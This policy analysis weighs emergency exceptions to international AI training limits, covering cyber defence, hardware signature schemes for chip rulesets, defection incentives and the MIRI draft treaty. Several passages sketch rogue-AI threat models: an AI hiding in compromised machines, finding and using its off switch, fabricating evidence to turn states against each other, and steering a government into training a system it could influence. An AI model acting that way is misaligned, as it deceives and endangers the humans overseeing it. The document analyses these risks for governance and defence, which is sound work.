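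In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) suggest that the United States make its own AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled military capabilities, rather than try to win or slow the race to advanced AI. In this scenario, defenders following that strategy would spend days 60 to 116 repairing software, preparing backups and protecting military communications. Existing models could do much of the software work.

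### AI in cyber defence in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic judged its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, too good at hacking for general release. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. The defenders' exclusive access ended on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

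The programme is a precedent for giving defenders privileged access to a model, which is different from letting them train one in an emergency. Anthropic had already trained Mythos Preview, almost certainly with far more than 10^24 FLOP. If the MIRI draft had been in force earlier, neither defenders nor attackers would have had the model.

Defenders made good use of AI in the following months. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in November that AI let people find and fix flaws faster than ever. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. But Horne also warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents, as Martin reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* (2026).

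Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), the attackers combined cheap open models, or access bought from illegal resellers, with software that security teams had developed to test their own defences. The weaknesses they exploited were not new, and standard good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks the NCSC saw. The attacks were also easy to detect, though later tools may be stealthier.

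These attackers did not need the largest models, so a limit on new training would not have stopped them. It might still have helped defenders. If the limit kept developers from training larger open models, the holders of restricted models would keep their lead for longer, although better algorithms would gradually erode it.

A larger model would also do little about the defenders' main difficulty. Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, argues that attackers can automate more easily because they can tell at once whether an attack worked. Defenders often have no clear measure of success, and they act on live systems, where a faulty repair can shut down a company as thoroughly as an attack. A person therefore has to weigh each action and answer for it. Chismon advises organisations to begin with low-risk tasks, such as summarising threat reports, and to judge further automation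 by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. The NCSC is developing a system called Cyber Shield, in which AI agents would find and fix weaknesses across government networks, but Chismon says that nobody yet knows how to make autonomous defence safe enough to deploy.

Some evidence points the other way. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) on 1 December, reports that these two OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. The network, Zero Energy, has stronger security than earlier tests and no deliberately planted way in. The NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) on the same day. If an opponent had a model like the Astra models and defenders had only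 models like Sol, a hundred thousand copies of Sol might not be enough. However, AISI tested attack, with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, and a model that is much better at attack may not be equally improved at defence.

### The case for a defensive exception

The gap on Zero Energy is probably the best technical reason for an exception. An agreement that froze its members' models at one capability level would leave them exposed to a rogue AI or a state that broke the limit and reached the next level. Members could respond by running more inference, but nobody knows how far that would make up for less capable models in this kind of contest.

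A defensive exception may also deter violations. A state is less likely to start a forbidden run if it expects the others to match it quickly, because it would then face the consequences of cheating without gaining a lasting head start. This works only if the others can start in time. If their chips blocked the run until every party agreed, the violator would have time to finish its own run unmatched.

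An exception might even protect the agreement. Scher and colleagues concede that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk that a covert project builds superintelligence against the risk of nullifying the agreement and building it themselves. A narrow permission to train a defensive model would give them a less drastic option than ending the agreement for everyone. States might also be more willing to join if they knew they would not be helpless against a cheater. Treaties on chemical and biological weapons make similar allowances for protective work.

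Officials may well ask for this in a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which current and former US officials and policy analysts played the president's senior advisers. They faced a cyberattack on robots, vehicles and infrastructure that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and learned a week later that rogue AI agents were behind it. In every run, some participants argued that only AI-enabled defences could counter such attacks in future, and wanted plans to develop these defences rapidly. The exercise did not include a compute limit, so it does not show whether participants would have broken one, or whether existing models would have satisfied them.

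### A defensive model is dangerous too

A model that can break into any machine where a rogue AI might hide can also break into hospitals, banks and military networks. The attackers of autumn 2026 used defensive testing software for their own purposes in this way. A larger defensive model would have the general capability that the limit exists to prevent, and would keep it after the emergency. If its developers lost control of it, there would be a second rogue AI.

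Narrower tools would reduce this risk, but Vermeer explains why they might also fail. The restrictions that keep a hunter/killer AI under control could make it too weak against an unrestricted opponent. Including an off switch is also risky because the rogue AI might discover it and use it. Vermeer treats the switch as desirable but optional for digital vermin.

More hardware is a partial answer. If capability depends on computing power as well as on the model, defenders could run a weaker model they understand on many more chips than the rogue AI has. They could also keep the model inside a guarded facility and send out only its products, such as software fixes and descriptions of malicious code for people to check. This would be slower than letting the model act on other people's networks, and a fast-moving AI might exploit the delay. But it would avoid the worst risk, and much of this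 work would not need an exception to a training limit.

### Offence may stay ahead of defence

Scher and colleagues doubt that defensive technology can make advanced AI safe. They think some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, may permanently favour the attacker, while others may favour the attacker at first and the defender eventually. It may eventually be possible to secure all critical computer systems, but AI systems will probably be able to attack them before other AI systems finish securing them. Superintelligent AI might also produce new kinds of weapon, and a single one that nobody could defend against would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

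If they are right, a defensive exception would give little protection and have serious drawbacks. A larger model does not help if the problem is that one attack in a thousand gets through, or that hospitals take months to install a patch. Chismon's argument about live systems leads to the same conclusion for cyber defence in the near term. Stopping a dangerous project early would then do much more good than matching it.

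People keep returning to the opposite view because a successful defence would protect against many threats at once. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that a defence that reliably stopped a superintelligence from doing harm would work whoever was behind it, whether a rogue AI, a rogue state or a company that tried to seize power. It would also make even freely available models safe, which a compute limit doesn't do for models that already exist.

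The window that Scher and colleagues describe is also a reason to prepare early. If attackers gain from a new model before defenders have used it to repair their systems, the defenders should have it first, as they did with Mythos Preview. The parties could approve a defensive run in peacetime and give the operators of power grids and hospitals several months with the model. An emergency waiver would come after the attacks had begun, when there might be no time for repairs.

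### Defensive runs and mutual suspicion

Suppose the United States suspects China of a secret training run and uses a defensive exception to start one of its own. China sees thousands of chips begin a forbidden computation. If it has no secret project, it knows that the stated reason is false and has to guess whether the Americans are mistaken or lying. Either way, it faces a rival that will soon have a more capable model, so it claims the exception too. The United States now sees a Chinese run, which seems to confirm its suspicion.

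This can happen even if both sides act in good faith, and a counter in the chip records defensive and aggressive runs the same way. Vermeer describes an extreme case in which the United States detonates nuclear weapons against a rogue AI and other nuclear powers retaliate because they cannot distinguish this from an attack on them. A training run leaves more time to explain, perhaps weeks, but the explanation would have to include evidence that the other side could check.

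In all four iterations of the RAND exercise, participants considered cooperation with China vital once they knew the attacker was a rogue AI. They wanted a back channel to Beijing set up beforehand so that officials on both sides would already be familiar with the threat. Under a compute limit, governments could use the same channel to announce a defensive run before it started and to invite inspectors.

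### Mistaken and fabricated evidence

Participants didn't learn who had attacked until the second half of the exercise. Before then, they had to consider China, terrorists and a rogue AI, each of which called for a different response. They would have treated a Chinese attack as an act of war and moved forces to preempt Chinese action around Taiwan. They wanted a broad coalition against terrorists, preferably including China, and China's rapid help to lock down networks against a rogue AI. A government cannot easily prepare for war with China while asking for its help, so a wrong guess in the first week could rule out the right response in the second week.

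False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 2% chance in any year that a rival is secretly training a forbidden model, and a 90% chance that intelligence services would notice. In 10% of the years without such a project, they wrongly conclude that there is one. With these figures, about five in six alarms would be false. If a single alarm were enough for any party to use the exception, most of the otherwise forbidden training runs it allowed would be unnecessary.

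Some evidence might be deliberately false. A government that wants a head start could invent or exaggerate an attack and refuse to publish the details, claiming that they would reveal its intelligence sources. A rogue AI might also fabricate evidence. Participants in one run wanted separate, trusted channels because the AI in the scenario had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications. The records that investigators rely on would travel over the same networks. An AI that could alter those records might gain from blaming a foreign state, since its opponents would then fight each other. It might also gain from persuading a government to train a more powerful system that the AI hoped to influence.

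The parties could demand evidence that does not depend on the affected networks, such as in-person inspections, physical power meters and testimony from engineers. Gathering it takes time, but the first steps against an attack do not have to wait. Participants in the exercise identified several measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, including protecting critical infrastructure better and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Neither requires a forbidden training run. A sensible rule would therefore allow shutdowns and extra inference on first suspicion but require much stronger proof for new training.

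### A jointly run defensive reserve

The parties could remove much of the suspicion by preparing the defence together. A joint defensive reserve would be one or more data centres that staff from rival states run and monitor together. In normal times the staff would maintain a set of approved models, practise on simulated outbreaks and send software fixes to all members. In a crisis they would already have the chips, the models and a working relationship. At the price Scher and colleagues give for 16 H100s, 10,000 H100s would cost about $310 million, a small sum for a group of governments.

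This goes further than anything in Scher and colleagues' main plan. They mention a globally monitored AI development project, but as one of the conditions that might allow governments to lift the restrictions altogether. A reserve would operate while the restrictions were still in force and would mostly run existing models. If it needed a larger model, the members would train it where all of them could see the data, the code and the size of the run, and none would gain a head start. Creating a reserve would also follow Vermeer's advice to coordinate before a crisis.

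A reserve would work much better against a rogue AI than against a member state, because all governments would have reason to fight the AI. They might still hesitate to reveal weaknesses in their own networks to rivals who could exploit them. A shared facility would also be an obvious target for the AI, so the members would want at least one backup in another country. The state hosting the chips could also seize them and any new model if relations broke down.

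If the emergency is a member's own secret project, that member would be helping to run the defence against itself. With a veto, it could delay the others until its model was ready. If the others could suspend its veto, a majority could accuse an innocent state to train a model without its consent. The members could reduce both risks by allowing the reserve to be used without a vote for repairing software and running existing models, and applying the veto only to new training. They would still have to decide how many members must approve a new run and whether to count the accused state's vote.

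## Exceptions by joint signature: two chip designs

A chip can check who has signed a permission, but not whether an emergency is real. Each approver (a state or bloc whose signature the chip requires) signs files with a secret key. The chip stores the matching public keys and uses them to confirm who signed a file and that nobody has altered it since. Whether an exception works in a crisis depends on how many approvers must sign and on what the chip does if they don't.

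Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would let approvers write almost any exception into the chips' rules if they all agreed. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has proposed signatures that switch on every chip or none, so nobody could exempt a single country, company or army.

### The guarantee processor

A three-part study for ARIA, a British government research agency, examines FlexHEGs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a sealed enclosure that holds an AI chip, its memory and a second chip called the guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can check it against a set of rules and block it. If someone tries to open the enclosure, it erases the secret keys inside and can also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic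 fuses. A government that tried to force its way past the limit in an emergency might therefore lose the chips it needed.

To enforce a limit on training, the guarantee processors must add up the work of thousands of chips. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that each processor keep a log of the operations every chip has contributed and attach it to any data it sends. The receiving processor merges this log with its own, keeping the higher figure for each chip. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. A single running total on chip A would reach 5,000, because it would count the first 2,000 twice. Separate entries for each chip give the correct total of 3,000.

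Data from outside the system could contain the results of earlier training, which complicates the count of operations. Petrie and Aarne propose that either an auditor vouch for such data or the chips impose a long delay, perhaps of months, with an allowance for small amounts. In a pandemic, the most useful data might be genomes that laboratories sequenced last week. An emergency permission would therefore have to cover the data as well as the number of operations. Otherwise, the chips could allow the training run but reject the genomes.

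### How approvers change the rules

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a basic procedure in which a new ruleset takes effect only when all the approvers have signed it. The approvers would be a few major states or blocs, and smaller states could act together as one approver.

Each ruleset expires after a fixed time, e.g. three months, measured by a clock in the device. Early versions might last only a month so engineers could correct bugs quickly. The owner has to install a newer ruleset before the old one expires, or the chip stops working. Without this deadline, an owner could avoid new restrictions by never updating.

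If the current ruleset expired before the approvers agreed on the next one, every chip would stop. The basic procedure therefore lets some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, postpone the expiry.

At expiry, a chip with a baseline ruleset would fall back on permanent, fairly restrictive rules instead of stopping. Petrie and colleagues suggest that these rules could always allow any computation on a small cluster, as well as workloads that authorities have signed as safe, such as inference on a named model or a common simulation. In the two emergencies discussed so far, protein simulations, existing biology models and AI agents that repair software could then keep running through any dispute between governments. However, the authorities could not withdraw their approval if a model later proved dangerous, and they could not reliably force owners to install corrections to the baseline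 ruleset. Aarne and Petrie expect a baseline ruleset to be very difficult to build into early versions of the hardware.

They also describe a "ratchet", under which rules can only become looser. The simplest way to create one is to make updates voluntary, since owners will then choose the updates that give them more freedom. After a serious AI incident, for example, the parties might ban all computations above a moderate size and then add exceptions for workloads they had found to be safe. A ratchet spares owners the fear of future restrictions and works well for standing carve-outs, but it suits emergency waivers poorly because a waiver would be permanent unless it contained its own end date. The parties also could not force owners to fix security flaws, or lower the threshold as better algorithms made smaller computations dangerous.

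### An emergency waiver, step by step

Suppose the approvers are the United States, China and the European Union, and the chips block any training run above 10^24 FLOP. The current ruleset expires on 31 March. On 1 March, doctors in Europe identify a new virus, and the EU wants to train a DNA model that covers it. As in the earlier pandemic example, the run would take 3 × 10^24 FLOP, or about three and a half days on 10,000 H100s.

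European engineers draft a ruleset that permits the run. A ruleset is normally the same for every chip, so the draft has to identify the 10,000 chips to avoid raising the limit for everyone. It also has to cap the run at 3 × 10^24 FLOP and name the training data. American and Chinese engineers then inspect the draft. They can't rush this, because an update may change anything in the ruleset, including the list of approvers.

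The United States signs on 6 March and China does not. The chips require three valid signatures and the file has only two, so they reject it. China may suspect a false claim, or it may want something in return for signing, such as easier access to advanced chips. The procedure does not require China to give a reason.

On 31 March, the United States and the EU use their majority to extend the old ruleset. Everyone's chips keep working, but that ruleset still contains the limit, so the EU still can't train its model. The power to extend protects the parties from a shutdown but doesn't help a party that needs the rules to change.

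If China had signed, the waiver would have taken effect as soon as the laboratory installed it. Ending it early would be harder because, as Petrie and colleagues point out, a chip's owner controls what information reaches it, so nobody can reliably order it to stop. Inspectors in the building could cut the power, which Koopmanschap and Barten regard as the dependable last resort. Otherwise, the other parties would have to wait for the waiver to expire.

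The power to extend also creates a loophole. If two of the three approvers can extend any ruleset, they can extend the one that contains the waiver, and a two-week exception that China agreed to could become permanent without its further consent. The drafters could prevent this by writing an end date into the waiver itself, after which the ordinary limit would resume. They would still need the cap on operations, since 10,000 chips could perform 6 × 10^24 FLOP in one week, twice what the EU requested.

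An emergency restriction would take effect more slowly than a waiver. If the approvers learned that a permitted kind of training had produced a rogue AI and all signed a ban, owners could ignore it until their current ruleset expired, up to three months later. Petrie and Aarne suggest that chips also require short-lived licences, each specifying the oldest ruleset the chip may still use. Weekly licences would cut the delay to a week, though owners would have to renew them more often.

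### Vetoes, hostages and secret signatures

If an action needs k of n signatures, any k approvers can take it without the others, and any n − k + 1 can block it. With three approvers, the possibilities are as follows.

| Signatures required | Approvers who can act without the others | Refusals that block the action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 |

If approvers block an extension of the current ruleset, everyone's chips stop. When all three signatures are necessary, one approver can wait until shortly before the deadline and demand concessions. Aarne and Petrie particularly worry about an approver that has secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips. By refusing to sign, it could disable its rivals' chips while its own kept running. If two signatures are enough, two approvers can still threaten to refuse together unless the third makes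 concessions.

If one signature is enough, no approver can coerce the others by refusing to sign, but cheating becomes easier. For instance, all three approvers might sign a stricter ruleset after new evidence of danger. One of them could then secretly sign an extension of the old ruleset and keep using it in a few data centres. The chips there would have no way to detect that a stricter ruleset existed.

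A high threshold for waivers could leave a real emergency unmet, while a low one could give a head start to whoever can meet it. A two-out-of-three rule would have let the United States and the EU overrule China in the example above. It would also let any two approvers grant each other waivers and refuse the third's requests. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto for this kind of reason. They add that a state might accept majority rule if it did not know whether it would be the one outvoted, since a majority could also restrain a state that was becoming too powerful.

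Aarne and Petrie note that when each approver has a veto, the one with the greatest tolerance for risk decides how strict the rules can become. By the same logic, the most suspicious approver decides whether anyone gets a waiver.

If some of the approvers could grant a waiver without the rest, they could do so secretly. Chips could report which ruleset they are running, but a government might hide some of its chips in a secret data centre and claim they had been lost in transit. Another idea is to keep each approver's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers every signature, so that an approver could not secretly issue two conflicting permissions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

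### Permissions narrower than a new ruleset

Approvers could agree faster if they had less to inspect. Petrie and colleagues describe operating licences that each permit one specific training run. The ruleset would state in advance that runs above the limit need a licence, and would specify whether all the approvers, a majority or only one must sign it. In the example, the approvers would examine a short file that listed the chips, data and number of operations. The file could not change any other rule. China could still block the licence, unless the parties had agreed to require fewer signatures for licences than for new rulesets.

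Petrie and Aarne's technical report describes a second possibility, in which a smaller majority could adjust a number in the ruleset within a range that everyone had approved beforehand. For instance, two of the three approvers might be able to raise the training limit from 10^24 to at most 5 × 10^24 FLOP for 30 days. The higher limit would apply to all parties, so no party would gain exclusive permission to train a larger model.

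This looks like a good arrangement for a pandemic. It would allow the DNA model, and an approver that abused the arrangement could train only a model about as large as DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B, which are already public. The parties would have to review the range regularly as algorithms improved. The arrangement would not help a government that wanted 10^27 FLOP to fight a rogue AI, because a range wide enough to allow that would remove most of the limit.

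### Buterin's all-or-none signatures

Buterin set out the alternative in *d/acc* (January 2025), a blog post about defensive technology. He would first try making people legally liable for the damage their AI systems cause, and offers the hardware scheme in case the world needs something stronger. The scheme is meant to make it possible to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment, to give people time to prepare.

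Industrial AI hardware would contain a trusted chip that needs a signature every week from each of three major international bodies, at least one of which has no military ties. If any of them withheld its signature, all of this hardware would stop within a week. The scheme would exclude consumer devices.

The same signatures would work on every device, but other designs allow much finer control. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a scheme in which thousands of small security blocks on each chip generate random numbers. A licence works only for the number it was made for, so whoever holds the keys can keep one laboratory running and shut down the rest. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an outside authority give each chip a finite budget of FLOP and renew it in light of current risks. An exception in that system could be a larger budget.

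Buterin rejects such flexibility because governments tend to exempt their own armed forces from safety rules, and he considers militaries the most likely source of a catastrophe from superintelligent AI. If every chip accepts the same signatures, a government can't get an exemption for its military alone.

It can't get an exception for a vaccine laboratory either. During a pause, the three bodies could help the laboratory only by switching all the hardware back on. If each of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips were as fast as an H100, switching them on for a week would allow about 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP, or 4,000 times as much as the EU's DNA model needs. The pause would also stop inference, so researchers would lose access to existing biology models in data centres. Volunteers could still run protein simulations at home, as they did in 2020.

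The effect of a pause on a rogue AI depends on where its copies are running. Buterin argues that cutting compute by a factor of 10 to 100 could decide a fast contest between people and a runaway superintelligence. This is plausible while the AI depends on data centres. Once it has spread to home computers, a pause would leave those copies running but shut down the data centres that give defenders their main advantage.

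Any one of the three bodies could stop the whole industry, and so could the loss of one body's key. Petrie's safeguards for off-switches would also help here. They include backup keys in several places, licences that last for days, and delivery by satellite or on storage devices if the network fails. Delivery would be much easier under Buterin's scheme, because one short message would serve every chip. In Petrie's illustration, by contrast, each chip has 1,000 security blocks and each block needs two licences a day, so a cluster of 10,000 chips would need 20 million licences a day.

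Buterin calls the scheme a stopgap, arguing that a laptop can probably do whatever a supercomputer could do five years earlier. Its rigidity is easier to accept for that reason, since a ban on all exceptions does less harm over one or two years than in a permanent agreement, which would have to last through several emergencies.

### When a waiver makes it pay to defect

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to work out when a party would gain by breaking an agreement. Two rival blocs each value continued cooperation at 1. If one defects, the other does the same as soon as it notices, and an unrestricted AI race begins. Losing the race counts as 0, and so does a catastrophe that harms both sides. Defection does not pay if

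U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

Here U(W) is the value of winning the race, P(doom) is the probability that the race ends in catastrophe, and P(W|D) is the probability that the first party to defect wins.

Aarne and Petrie think it reasonable to assume that U(W) is at most 1.5 and P(doom) at least 0.1. A state that wanted as much territory and wealth as possible might put U(W) between 2 and 10, while one content with its present position would put it near 1. For P(doom), they start from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median answer was at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They assume the risk would be higher without international coordination. With U(W) = 1.5 and P(doom) = 0.1, defecting is the better choice when P(W|D) exceeds 0.74.

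An emergency waiver could push a party over that line. Suppose, for illustration, that the first party to defect would have a 60% chance of winning without a waiver. The product is 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.81, so the party does better to cooperate. If a waiver lets it train a larger model than its rival has, and its chance of winning rises to 80%, the product becomes 1.08. The party then gains by breaking the rest of the agreement, even if the emergency was real and it applied in good faith. The waiver would also reduce the rival's expected value after a defection from 0.54 to 0.27, which gives the rival a good reason to withhold its signature.

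The waiver would be less dangerous if it did not change the balance between the parties, for instance because both received the new model or the limit rose for both. It would also be less dangerous if the parties feared a race more. With P(W|D) at 0.8, defection is no longer worthwhile once P(doom) is above about 17%.

Refusing a waiver can also be destabilising, although the model does not include this. Cooperation is worth less than usual to a government whose citizens are dying while its chips are locked. If its value falls from 1 to 0.8, the original product of 0.81 exceeds it, and defection becomes the better option. The government would then have a motive to break the controls, even if it had been content with the agreement before the emergency.

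Aarne and Petrie write that defection never pays if P(doom) is above 1/U(W), but the correct threshold, from their own inequality with P(W|D) at its maximum of 1, is 1 − 1/U(W). For U(W) = 1.5, the printed threshold is 67% and the correct one is 33%. The two agree when U(W) is 2, and above that the printed threshold is too low. If U(W) is 4, the printed threshold is 25% and the correct one is 75%. With a 30% risk of catastrophe and a 60% chance of winning, the product is then 4 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 1.68, so defection would pay even though the risk is above the printed threshold. The error does not affect the limit of 0.74.

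The results depend heavily on U(W). If U(W) is 2 instead of 1.5, the highest safe value of P(W|D) drops from 0.74 to 0.56, and the agreement would be fragile even without waivers. Aarne and Petrie also acknowledge that states would probably rather lose to other humans than be destroyed by AI. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, and U(W) were still 1.5, the highest safe value would be 0.68. The model is more useful for seeing which way a waiver pushes the parties than for predicting whether a particular waiver would break an agreement.

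### Why verification alone may be more stable

The guarantee processors in FlexHEG chips could produce trustworthy reports of what the chips had done instead of enforcing rules, and governments would respond to violations themselves. Although any party could break such an agreement at any time, Aarne and Petrie think it would probably be more stable than one with automatic rules, as long as it dealt with the risks that motivated it.

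This is because the other parties' chips would be unrestricted, so they could respond just as quickly. A party that broke the agreement first would gain little, and P(W|D) would stay close to 0.5. Under automatic rules, a state might spend years secretly looking for a way to disable the controls on its own chips. A firmware flaw could free a very large number of them at once, while rivals' chips stayed locked. If this gave the state a 90% chance of winning, the product would be about 1.2.

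The rivals would then need a defensive exception, and under the basic procedure every approver must sign it, including the state that broke the rules. They could try to break their own controls, but they would start years behind. Aarne and Petrie think the mere possibility of such a one-sided failure could make automatic rules unacceptable to many key states. Waiving the requirement for an accused state's signature would invite false accusations, as it would in a joint defensive reserve.

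Verification also lets a state with a genuine emergency act first and explain afterwards. But if the agreement collapsed, every party could immediately use its large numbers of unrestricted chips for forbidden training, and the resulting race could be very fast and dangerous. Aarne and Petrie observe that the danger of such a race might itself deter defection. It would also make a collapse worse if one happened. Automatic rules would be safer if a few hours of forbidden computation could give a state a decisive advantage, because nobody could respond in time. Aarne and Petrie did not find such a rapid advantage plausible in April 2025, but their judgement is less secure now because AI systems have become much more capable, particularly at hacking.

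Petrie and colleagues describe a compromise called a binding commitment. A state locks its own chips to a ruleset for a fixed period, and the chips prove to other states that it has done so. The state can't cancel the commitment early, but it can let it lapse without anyone's permission. If each party made a 30-day commitment and replaced it with a new one whenever ten days remained, a state facing an emergency could lift its own limit after 10 to 30 days. The others would notice the missed renewal and have ten days to ask questions, send inspectors or prepare to lift their own limits. The wait might matter little for a pandemic model that needs two weeks of preparation anyway, but it would probably be too long for a government under attack from a rogue AI.

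## Exceptions granted by an international body: the MIRI draft agreement and other plans

Signature schemes determine how many approvers must agree to an exception, but not who examines a request, how long that takes, or what the applicant can do after a refusal. The treaty text that Scher and colleagues drafted for MIRI in November 2025 addresses some of these questions. It has no article on emergencies, but several of its clauses could work as exceptions. The United States and China could use these clauses to permit almost anything within hours if they agreed, but very little would be permitted if they disagreed.

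### Two governments and a technical body

The agreement's Executive Council sets policy, and its first members are the United States and China. The Coalition Technical Body (CTB) does the daily work, such as tracking chips and reviewing training runs. The CTB's head, the Director-General, serves a four-year term that the Council can renew once.

The Council takes all active decisions by consensus, and each member can veto the CTB's decisions. Other parties can raise concerns and recommend changes but cannot vote, so a request from Brazil or India needs the consent of two rivals. Scher and colleagues expect the Council to expand if necessary but want to keep it small so that it can respond quickly. Each new member could also block requests. If each member independently refused one request in ten, 81% of requests would be approved with two members but only 59% with five.

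| Clause | What it allows | Who decides | Time limit | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IV(4), carve-out | Training above 10^24 FLOP | Director-General | None | Either Council member |
| IV(2), approval | Any training run above 10^22 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors | None | Either inspector |
| III(4), thirty-day change | New thresholds | Director-General | Takes effect at once | Either Council member after 30 days, possibly sooner |
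| V(6), emergency transfer | Moving chips without 14 days' notice | The party that moves them | Report "as soon as practicable" | Nobody beforehand |
| XIV, amendment | Any change to the agreement | Council | Takes effect on consensus | Either Council member |
| XII, Protective Action | Sabotage or force against a forbidden project | Any party | None in an emergency | Nobody beforehand |
| XV, withdrawal | Leaving the agreement | The party that leaves | 12 months' notice | Nobody, but the party loses its large chip clusters |

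### Carve-outs above the ban

Under Article IV(4), the CTB may authorise carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else the Director-General considers safe. A carve-out can permit runs above 10^24 FLOP under CTB oversight, and can make approval the normal outcome for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The draft sets no maximum size and requires no end date.

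This clause would work well for preparation. The parties could agree on a medical carve-out before an emergency and use it to train a reserve model of human viruses. The clause would be harder to use in a hurry, because Article IV(2) sets separate conditions for every run above 10^22 FLOP. The developer has to show the CTB all the training code and data and estimate the total number of operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility then have to approve the run in writing, and either may refuse or demand changes. The draft doesn't exempt carve-outs from this step, so a government that objects could block the run at either stage.

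The run must also use only techniques on a whitelist that the CTB maintains. This could delay biology models in particular. Evo 2's developers wrote new algorithms for their model, and a team that did the same in an emergency would have to get them onto the whitelist before using them.

The draft also bans post-training above 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the limit for new models. It treats all further training of models that existed before the agreement as post-training, and counts only the new computation toward the limit. Fine-tuning Evo 2 on a new coronavirus, at about 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP, would therefore need no permission. Cyber defenders would come closer to the limit. Training a large existing model by trial and error on 100 billion tokens takes about 8 × 10^22 FLOP, and would reach the limit at 125 billion tokens. Defenders would probably need their first exception to improve a model they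 already had, long before they tried to train a new one.

### The thirty-day power

If inaction poses a security risk, Article III(4) lets the Director-General immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research. Each change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

The clause doesn't specify whether limits can be raised or only lowered, so a Director-General might try to use it to raise one. Pandemics and rogue AIs are both security risks in the ordinary sense. But Scher and colleagues probably meant the power for tightening the rules after an unexpected advance in AI. In their commentary, they describe the agreement as resilient to short-term pressure because relaxing the thresholds requires consensus in the Council.

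Whether a temporary change tightens or loosens the limit matters because developers can resume their work after a tightening lapses, but they keep any models they trained during a loosening. In thirty days, 10,000 H100s at 10^15 FLOP per second each could perform 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, or 26 times the ban's threshold. The higher limit would also apply to every party, including those with no emergency.

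Even then, raising the ban threshold would not be enough to start a run, because the American and Chinese inspectors would still have to approve it. The Director-General could avoid the need for their approval only by raising the monitoring threshold above the size of the planned run, which would let every party train models of that size without telling anyone.

The draft also leaves unclear whether a Council member can stop a change on the first day. Members can veto CTB decisions in general, but the thirty-day clause mentions a veto only for extending a change. Nor does the draft specify whether the Director-General can issue the same change again on day 31. Officials could argue about such questions when they arose, but engineers who built the rule into chips would have to choose an answer in advance. The cautious choice would be simple to build, since a chip could accept the Director-General's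 signature alone for a lower limit and require the Council members' signatures for a higher one.

### Moving chips and switching them off

Parties normally have to announce a transfer of AI chips 14 days ahead and wait for the CTB's approval. Under Article V(6), a party that moves chips in an emergency for safety or security reasons can instead report the transfer as soon as practicable, and the CTB then checks the report. A government could use this to move chips away from a flood or a war. The clause doesn't change what the chips may compute, so it can't replace a carve-out. It could make cheating somewhat easier, because inspectors may lose track of the chips for a while and the draft sets no fixed deadline for the report. If the chips went straight into a hidden data centre, 10,000 H100s at the speed assumed above could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in a little over a day.

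Article VII includes remote deactivation among the methods the CTB may adopt. It would let the Council disable chips if nobody could verify that their owner was complying. Since the Council decides by consensus, the United States and China could each block the deactivation of their own chips, but together they could switch off anyone else's. If the Council couldn't agree, the chips would keep running, whereas chips with an expiring ruleset stop if the approvers can't agree.

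A related clause requires owners to power off their AI hardware if the CTB concludes that its verification methods no longer give enough assurance. During a cyberattack, a rogue AI might trigger this shutdown by disabling a data centre's cameras and power sensors, and defenders would lose chips they were using against it. Inspectors inside the building might still be able to vouch for the chips, and a Council member could veto the shutdown.

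The CTB may also restrict the connections between chips. Training needs much faster connections than inference does, so a data centre with slow network cables can run existing models but can't practically train large new ones. If a government then received permission for an emergency training run, technicians would have to replace the cables first.

### A pandemic request under the draft

Suppose doctors in Brazil identify a new virus on 1 March. Brazil's laboratories can immediately run and fine-tune existing biology models. The government also wants to train a new DNA model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which would take three and a half days on 10,000 H100s.

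Brazil asks the Director-General for a medical carve-out. The Director-General has to judge whether the model is safe, which is hard because a model that covers human viruses could also help someone make a weapon. If the Director-General approves the carve-out, the United States or China may still veto it. If neither does, Brazil gives the CTB access to the code and data, and the two inspectors examine them and sign.

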